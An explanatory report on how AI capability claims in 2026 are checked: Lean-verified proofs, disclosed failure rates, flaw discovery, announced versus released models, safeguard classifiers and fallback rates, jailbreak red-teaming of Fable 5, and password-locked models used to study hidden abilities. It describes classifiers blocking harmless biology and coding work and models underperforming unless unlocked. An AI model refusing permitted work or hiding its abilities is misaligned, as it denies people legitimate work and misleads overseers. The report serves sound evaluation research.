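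The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for a person to check. The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the process. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported file. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem he had proved matched Mathlib's statement word for word. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof.

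Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The exported file was also inert, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with the checking.

The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but nobody yet understands all of it, according to Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, cited in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

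### What a Lean check does not cover

Lean checks the theorem in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper or the press release. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different solutions.

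The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, is more serious. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists reviewed it. After the Lean code was released, Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. If he is right, OpenAI overstated what its model had achieved, even if the proof has no errors.

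Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is new, so it would accept a formal version of an old one. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found proofs in existing papers that the list's keeper, Thomas Bloom, had missed.

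### Failures, costs and human help

A correct proof shows that some combination of model, computing time and people produced it. To estimate how often the model fails, we also need the number of problems it attempted. OpenAI did not give that number when it published ten results from an internal version of Astra on 1 August. Willison pointed out at the time that nobody knew how many other problems it had tried without success.

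In October OpenAI did disclose how many problems its model had attempted. It solved 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) attributes the Navier–Stokes solution and the October results to the same model, so the difference in success rates may come mostly from the choice of problems. According to Infobae, Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders could then see which kinds of problem it tends to fail on and try public models on them.

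Outsiders can also set the number of problems in advance. For the First Proof challenge in early 2026, leading mathematicians chose ten research problems whose solutions they had never published. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. OpenAI first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, leaving at least five it considered likely correct, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. People had helped prompt the model, against the rules, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. Even a known success rate can therefore overstate what a model does alone.

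Costs are also easy to misread, because the reported average may leave out failed attempts. OpenAI says the average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly would cost $100 to $1,000. If that average covers only the successes, and each failed attempt used as much computing, then each of the 372 published problems took about 32 hours and cost $1,100 to $10,800 once failed attempts are counted.

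In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes a statement that the solutions for the ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in tokens to find. That figure appears to be the total for all ten, but Willison took it to be the cost of each one.

How much humans helped is the hardest part to check. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

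A model that completes a promising plan has shown less ability than one that also devised the plan, and the source of the plan can be disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes with public AI tools. Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI denies any wrongdoing.

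In August, an Anthropic employee told an unreleased Claude to make a real attempt at proving the Riemann hypothesis. It worked alone for about a day and a half, tested 650 ideas, and found new bounds on the zeros but no proof, according to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*. In the autumn, Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. He steered it toward a promising approach, though he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. The second attempt had an expert, far more time and possibly a better model, so nobody can say which of these explains the difference in results.

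| Demonstration in 2026 | Problems attempted | Reported effort | Known human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, OpenAI, February | 10, chosen by outsiders | One week allowed | People helped to prompt the model |
| Ten results, OpenAI, August | Not disclosed | About $2,000 in tokens, probably in total | People prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Bounds on zeta zeros, Anthropic, August | One | 60 subagents, 31 million output tokens | An employee set the task; mathematicians checked the result |
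| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, September | One chosen target | Reportedly 10,000 agents and $15 million | Disputed |
| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | Average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Usually one prompt, according to OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic, November | One chosen target | About six weeks of joint work | A mathematician steered the approach |

OpenAI's October announcement gives no score for a released model on the same 4,000 problems. A released model that solved 8% of them would have produced about 320 results, almost as many as the unreleased model. One that solved 0.1% would have produced four. The 722 manuscripts are compatible with either rate.

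Some public products can contribute to research. According to ETV Bharat, Meta said its Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. But this was joint work on problems that people chose, so we can't infer from it how Muse Spark would have done on OpenAI's list.

### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

Software flaws are easier to confirm than long proofs because an engineer can often trigger them and watch the program crash. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old.

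Anthropic's human reviewers had checked 198 of the reports by then. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. These reports had already passed an automated filter, so the percentages do not measure how many false alarms the model raised. Mozilla, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's abilities, provided better confirmation later that month. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

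Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and attackers could have used the details. Instead, it published cryptographic commitments, each made by running a private report through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the report, or write a different report that produces the same string. Once developers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can recompute the string and compare it with the one from April.

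A match proves that Anthropic had that exact report in April, but not that the model found the flaw without help or that the flaw is real, which takes a separate test. Outsiders can also count the strings that Anthropic never explains, so the company cannot quietly drop reports that turned out to be wrong.

As with the proofs, the cost of a success depends on whether one counts the failed runs. Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for a later project on weaknesses in cryptography, and Willison reported that the company told Mythos Preview in its prompts that it was not looking for "low hanging fruit".

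AISLE, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, soon challenged the idea that this work needed Mythos Preview. It isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had described and gave it to small, inexpensive models, including open-weight ones. All eight models it tried recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

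The test gave the models the location of the flaw, which is often the hardest thing to find. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed. A model that always flags the flawed function but also flags 5% of the sound ones will produce about 500 false alarms and one real discovery. It would still get a perfect score on a test that showed it only the flawed function. To measure the gap properly, a tester would have to give both models the whole program, or at least include corrected versions of the code to check whether the small model wrongly flags them.

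AISLE acknowledged that it had isolated the code, so its test showed that small models can recognise these flaws, not that they would have found them. It argued that a well-designed system around a small model can do much of the searching by splitting a program into pieces and checking each alarm. This is plausible, and a team without access to Mythos Preview could then get further than the model's restricted status suggests, but the test did not include that search.

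Anthropic's best evidence of a gap concerns exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview flaws in Firefox that its public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Both models started with known flaws, so differences in finding them cannot explain the result. Anthropic was testing its own products, and a better harness might have helped Opus 4.6, but a difference that large would be hard to close with prompting alone.

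### When the announced version was not the one on sale

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can compare it with the version in the announcement. Three cases from 2024 and 2025 show how far the two can differ.

| Test | Announced version | Released version | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium | Weights, computing time and tuning |
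| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Probably computing time, along with the model and the set of problems |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Tuning |
| Google's Deep Think on the 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 points, gold | Bronze level | Mainly computing time |

OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024. ARC Prize tested the preview on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing.

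The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize could not get a reliable score at the high setting because too many attempts failed to finish. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it used less compute at every setting. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the test's public practice puzzles, and the released model on none of them. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the drop came from the weights.

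The released o3 also scored lower than the preview on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score above 25% for o3 in December, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, measured about 10% for the released version. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different subset of the problems, since the set had grown from 180 to 290 between the two tests. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing. Customers may therefore have received a model about as good as the preview was with ordinary amounts of computing, but without the extra computing that produced the higher score.

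No one has reported that Meta used extra computing for its demonstration. In April 2025 it announced that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which its announcement mentioned only in small print. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operators added it. Voters may have preferred the experimental version's longer, chattier answers, so the 30-place gap does not mean that the public model was much worse at coding or reasoning.

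Private testing gave Meta a further advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the company had tried 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the launch. Choosing the highest scorer exaggerates quality even if all the variants are equally good, because the top score is partly luck. If each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest scorer of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

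Google was more open about the difference. In July 2025, an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The contest's officials graded its answers and gave it 35 points. On 1 August, Google began selling a faster version to subscribers. Google said that the olympiad model took hours to solve a problem, and that the faster version reached bronze level on the same problems in its own tests. Bronze that year meant 19 to 27 points, which is 8 to 16 fewer than the olympiad model scored.

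Google had also trained the olympiad model on selected solutions and given it general hints about such problems. Google called the product a variation of that model, so it is unclear whether the weights were identical. A few mathematicians received the slower version. OpenAI announced the same score that July for an experimental model, which also reasoned for hours. Former medallists graded its answers, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model in the following months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

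GPT-6 Astra may be a comparable case from 2026. OpenAI credited the ten August results to "an internal version of Astra", then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) attributed new results in several of the same fields to the released model. The two versions may be identical, but the shared name is not enough to establish that, since the two versions of o3 also shared a name and were different.

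A customer could give the released Astra the same ten problems, but the solutions are now public, and the model might find them online or have seen them in training. A fair test would need unsolved problems of similar difficulty and as much computing as OpenAI used in August. The $2,000 figure gives a rough budget for such a test. But because OpenAI did not disclose its failures, even ten failed attempts would not show that the released model was weaker.

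## Outside tests with and without the restrictions

The best way to measure how a restriction affects performance is to test the same model with and without it, changing nothing else. Anthropic made a close approximation of this test possible in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights. If they perform differently on a task at the same effort, the cause is either chance or the safeguards around the model.

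Most outside testers could test only Fable 5, because Anthropic did not sell Mythos 5 to the public. They recorded how often Fable 5's safeguards intervened and had to infer how Mythos 5 would compare.

### What the classifiers catch

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation by competitors. Another safeguard limited help with AI research. Anthropic at first hid it from users and later changed it to trigger a fallback as well.

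The cyber classifiers are meant to block exploit writing and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. In Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers simply blocked its responses. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs, so the results show what an ordinary customer would get.

The biology classifiers are much broader than the older ones, which blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic sends most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, including, it acknowledges, some for harmless work. Customers in these fields may lose a lot. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of the company's Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

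Mythos 5 also has restrictions, which depend on the customer. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the security partners in Project Glasswing. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber ones, for selected biology researchers.

When a request to Fable 5 is flagged in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says it informs the user. Through the API, the customer gets a refusal unless they have turned on a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

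### Why the reported rates differ

Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and that the model's performance in those sessions was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". The second claim is plausible because Fable 5 runs on the same weights as Mythos 5 when no classifier intervenes. The 95% figure comes from Anthropic's early usage data, which outsiders cannot check.

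Outside testers found fallback more often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded it on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the affected tasks were science questions. The company separately reported a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA, its test of real-world work tasks.

| Test or data | What the rate counts | Share with fallback or refusal |
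|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early usage data | Sessions | Under 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | Questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| ProgramBench, a programming test | Tasks | 100% |

These rates can all be right, because each test covers a different mix of subjects. An average can also hide how unevenly the classifiers affect customers. Suppose biologists account for 4% of sessions and encounter a fallback in all of them, while other users encounter one in 1% of theirs. The overall rate is then just under 5%, which matches Anthropic's claim, even though the biologists never complete a session on Fable 5 alone. The average also excludes biologists who have stopped using the product.

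The fallback rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. A session can contain many requests, and it counts as a session with fallback if even one is flagged. If each request independently had a 1% chance of triggering the classifiers, 18% of sessions with 20 requests would include a fallback.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 at launch because Anthropic requires all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so it can investigate misuse. ARC Prize sends private tasks to the companies whose models it tests, and requires those companies to agree to keep no data. It offered to publish results if it could test Fable 5 without handing over the questions. The standoff may have been temporary, since the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Fable 5 with the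 newer Claude Opus 5 on an ARC-AGI test. Opus 5 had verified scores from ARC Prize on the day of its release in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### What a blended score contains

When testers allow fallback, they get a blended score for two models. If r is the share of tasks rerouted, F is Fable 5's pass rate on the tasks it keeps, and O is the pass rate on the rerouted ones, then

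blended score = (1 − r) × F + r × O.

Counting every refusal as a failure sets O to zero. This can make a large difference to the score, as Vals AI, another benchmarking company, found on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many biology and cyber questions that the company turned on Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The blended score was 93.18%, which put Fable 5 in second place. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

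The two scores differ by 37.6 points. That whole gap must come from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal, so the classifiers stopped at least 37.6% of the test questions. If Opus 4.8 got 93% of the rerouted questions right, the classifiers stopped about 40% of the test, and Fable 5 got about 93% of the remaining questions right. The fall to 94th place was therefore caused by missing answers rather than worse ones.

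A developer whose program calls the API without a fallback gets roughly the lower score. A customer with fallback loses almost nothing on this test. Mowshowitz reports that the new model scored about 94% in Anthropic's own results, which is less than a point above the blended score and within Vals AI's margin of error. But Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top, so the test cannot show whether Opus 4.8 would help a chemist with an unsolved problem less than the new model would.

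In Vals AI's overall index, the same change in counting lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

### Agents' Last Exam

The effect is harder to work out on long tasks, because a classifier can intervene after Fable 5 has already done some of the work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from projects that professionals had completed in 55 fields, from law to engineering. A model gets a virtual computer and up to five hours per task, and passes only with full marks. In most cases, software marks the task by checking the files the model produces.

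Fable 5, running in Claude Code, passed 22.0% of the 152 public tasks, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in the same harness and 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of Fable 5's tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over.

These figures do not quite fit together. The formula gives

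0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%,

one point below the published 22.0%. Rounding cannot account for a whole point. To get 22.0% from those two pass rates, the rerouted share would have to be about 15%.

Repeated runs are the most likely explanation. No whole number of passes out of 152 gives 22.0%, since 33 passes would be 21.7% and 34 would be 22.4%. The overall figure must therefore be an average of some kind, and Sun and colleagues did run some configurations more than once. The separate pass rates do fit whole numbers, since 23 of 101 tasks is 22.8% and 9 of 51 is 17.6%. Together they make 32 passes, or 21.1%. The evaluators may have taken the split from a single run and the overall score from several. This is a reconstruction from rounded percentages, and only their task-by-task records could confirm it.

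### Running each model alone

It is tempting to treat the 5.2-point difference between 22.8% and 17.6% as the cost of the safeguards. But the two rates come from different tasks, and the rerouted ones may have been easier or harder for any model. The cost to a customer is

loss = r × (M − O),

where M is the pass rate that the unrestricted model would have had on the rerouted tasks. To find M, someone must run Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, on exactly those tasks. Running Opus 4.8 alone on them is also necessary. Otherwise, nobody can separate what Opus 4.8 contributed from what Fable 5 had done before the switch.

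Existing figures allow a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on Agents' Last Exam. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's 22.8% on the tasks it kept with 15.8% for Opus 4.8, which is also Opus 4.8's rate on the whole test. If both figures are for the same tasks, Opus 4.8 did about equally well on the kept and rerouted tasks, so neither group was clearly harder. If Fable 5 would also have passed 22.8% of the rerouted tasks without its safeguards, then they lowered its score by 5.2 points on the 35% of tasks that were rerouted, or 1.8 points overall.

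ProgramBench is a cleaner case because the classifiers block all of it. Mowshowitz reports results from Anthropic in which Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93%, depending on the setting, and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%. A Fable 5 customer whose requests all go to Opus 4.8 should therefore lose about five points. The figures are Anthropic's own, but they compare the two models on the same test, which the outside evaluations of Fable 5 could not do.

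So even a 100% rerouting rate can cause only a small loss if the fallback model is nearly as good. The loss can be much larger in exploit development. Anthropic found that Opus 5, a newer public model than Opus 4.8, was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, although it had become better at finding them.

### A stricter classifier on the same model

After an export-control order interrupted access to Fable 5, Anthropic restored the model with a new cyber classifier. Mercor, which tests AI models on professional work, had results from before and after the change, which made this an unplanned experiment.

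In June, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reported that Fable 5 solved 65.5% (±6.2 points) of the tasks in Mercor's software engineering test. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that Fable 5 solved 54.8% after the re-release. Its lead over Opus 4.8 had shrunk by more than half, although Anthropic had not announced a weaker model.

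| Mercor's test | June | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Diagnosing faults from system data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults. Mercor blames the new classifier, which it says flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. The unchanged result on professional services work supports this. If Anthropic had degraded the model itself, or given it less computing time, that score would probably have fallen too. (Mercor's June post gave 45.0% for professional services work, slightly more than the 43.6% in its later comparison, but neither figure suggests a large drop.)

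The 19-point drop on diagnosis is a little surprising. Opus 4.8 trailed Fable 5 by 26 points on diagnosis in June. If rerouted tasks went as well as Opus 4.8's tasks usually do, the classifier would have had to reroute about three quarters of the diagnosis tasks to cause that drop. Either it rerouted that many, or switching to Opus 4.8 partway through a task does more harm than using Opus 4.8 from the start.

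### Whether the classifiers hold

All these scores come from people using Fable 5 as intended. To test whether the restrictions hold against an attacker, Anthropic relied on red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

Anthropic's external bug bounty, which offered rewards for successful attacks, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Other outside teams had also failed to find one for long tasks by launch, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It wants to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

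One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, each in a single message, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. For example, after 100 independent attempts with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The test also did not cover attacks spread over many messages.

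This evidence suggests that Fable 5's restrictions had a real effect in June, at least against attackers without much skill or time. It is weaker evidence that they would work against a well-funded team. For such a team, the institute's early progress matters more than the number of hours in the bug bounty, because one success would give an attacker much of what Mythos 5 can do.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

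The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how many steps different models complete in a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, averaged 16 steps. The restricted Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and, in a later round, in 6 of 10. In May, GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10.

Small differences in reliability have a large effect on a task this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a modest improvement at the hardest ones could still double the completion rate.

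Ten attempts is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a result of 3 out of 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. Even if Mythos Preview had not improved between the two rounds, a difference at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5 tied with Mythos Preview's first round, but either model could still be much better than the other.

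With that caution, the restricted model's lead over its closest rival looks short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a May result from GPT-5.5 came between 24 and 54 days later. Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10 suggests it may have kept some advantage after that, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

Whether the public also caught up depends on which version of GPT-5.5 the institute tested. If it tested the version sold to the public, with its usual safeguards, then paying customers had access to a comparable ability within two months. If it tested a version with safeguards removed, the result shows only that OpenAI's underlying model had caught up, and a customer who asked for the same attack might have been refused.

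### Tasks too long or too hard to measure

METR compares models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR considers estimates above about 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. It doesn't have enough very long ones. If a public model had a true horizon of 20 hours and an internal model had one of 60, METR could report with some confidence only that both exceed 16 hours.

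Very hard tests cause the opposite problem. On the 38 hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both passed none, and each averaged 5.2% for partial progress. A tester who used only these tasks would have found no gap between the two models, although Fable 5 was clearly better elsewhere in the test.

### The limits on the public GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, classified the model's cyber capability as Critical, the first time the company had done so. Under OpenAI's definition, that means Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

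The public version reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but refuses more advanced tasks, such as building a working demonstration of an exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its tier for defensive security work.

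Some of OpenAI's published scores therefore describe a model that most customers cannot use. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and found that Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI notes that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access and "not the default production configuration". This comparison measures progress from one model to the next, so measuring the effect of the restrictions would require testing Astra with and without them on the same flaws.

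The result would be harder to interpret than a comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5, because OpenAI uses classifiers and also trained Astra to refuse. In OpenAI's own tests, which used jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse. With the classifiers off, Astra would still refuse many requests, and a tester could mistake those refusals for a lack of ability.

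The public version of Astra may also behave differently for different users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people who pay the same price can get different answers to the same question. An outside tester would have to know how OpenAI had classified the test account before applying the results to anyone else.

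OpenAI warned that its safeguards could interrupt harmless work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security. When its monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A tester could therefore record the same interruption as a delay in ChatGPT or Codex and as a failure in the API.

### Refusals in Fable 5.1

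Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with somewhat looser restrictions. Anthropic now lets all customers search source code for vulnerabilities, and says its classifiers stop fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They still intervene more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider margin of safety because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber work.

Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens when it ran Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index. In June, the company reported fallback on 8% of tasks. These figures don't show whether the fallback rate fell, because flagged tasks could account for a smaller share of tokens than of tasks if their answers are short.

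Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is more useful because it gives scores both with fallback and with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. The two scores differed by about one point on the overall index. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and from 22.90% to 10.69% on SRE Bench.

On SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores correspond to 60 successes in total and 28 without fallback help, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 assisted tasks (16%). The weaker models may have caused much of that difference, but the classifiers may also have flagged the harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the same calculation gives 86% for the tasks Fable 5.1 handled alone and 70% for the 23 assisted tasks. Neither benchmark shows how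 the unrestricted model would have done on the assisted tasks.

Biologists still get many refusals. LatchBio, a biology software company, found in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that the safeguards blocked both dangerous and harmless tasks. On most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical case, Fable 5.1 had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a common format for data on individual cells. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model so that a late refusal does not waste the work already done.

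## Experiments on abilities a model does not show

A tester can check the logs to see when Fable 5's classifiers have affected a score, but other causes of a low score don't appear there. The model may be unable to do the task, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, too little computing time or the wrong tools. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites language models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who did the same would have underestimated those models.

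### Why a test score is a lower bound

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers. A reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself. For example, it can tell a model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

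One good prompt is enough to prove that a model has an ability. To prove that it lacks one, a tester would have to rule out every prompt that nobody has tried. The same goes for tools, computing time and further training:

best score with the methods tried ≤ best score with any method.

Testers can only report the left side. More effort can raise it, but no amount of effort shows that it has reached the right side. (A score can also be too high, if the model was lucky or had seen the answers in training.)

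### Password-locked models

To find out how well testers recover hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding the ability themselves. They finetuned a strong model on example answers that came from a strong model when the prompt contained a password and from a much weaker one when it did not. The finetuned model performed well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the good performance without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

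On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, finetuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, demonstrations alone never brought the model up to its score with the password. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

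The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the locked model was trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below its own hidden ability. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by finetuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests.

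A tester without good demonstrations can still train the model by rewarding right answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so bad at the subject that there were few right answers to reward.

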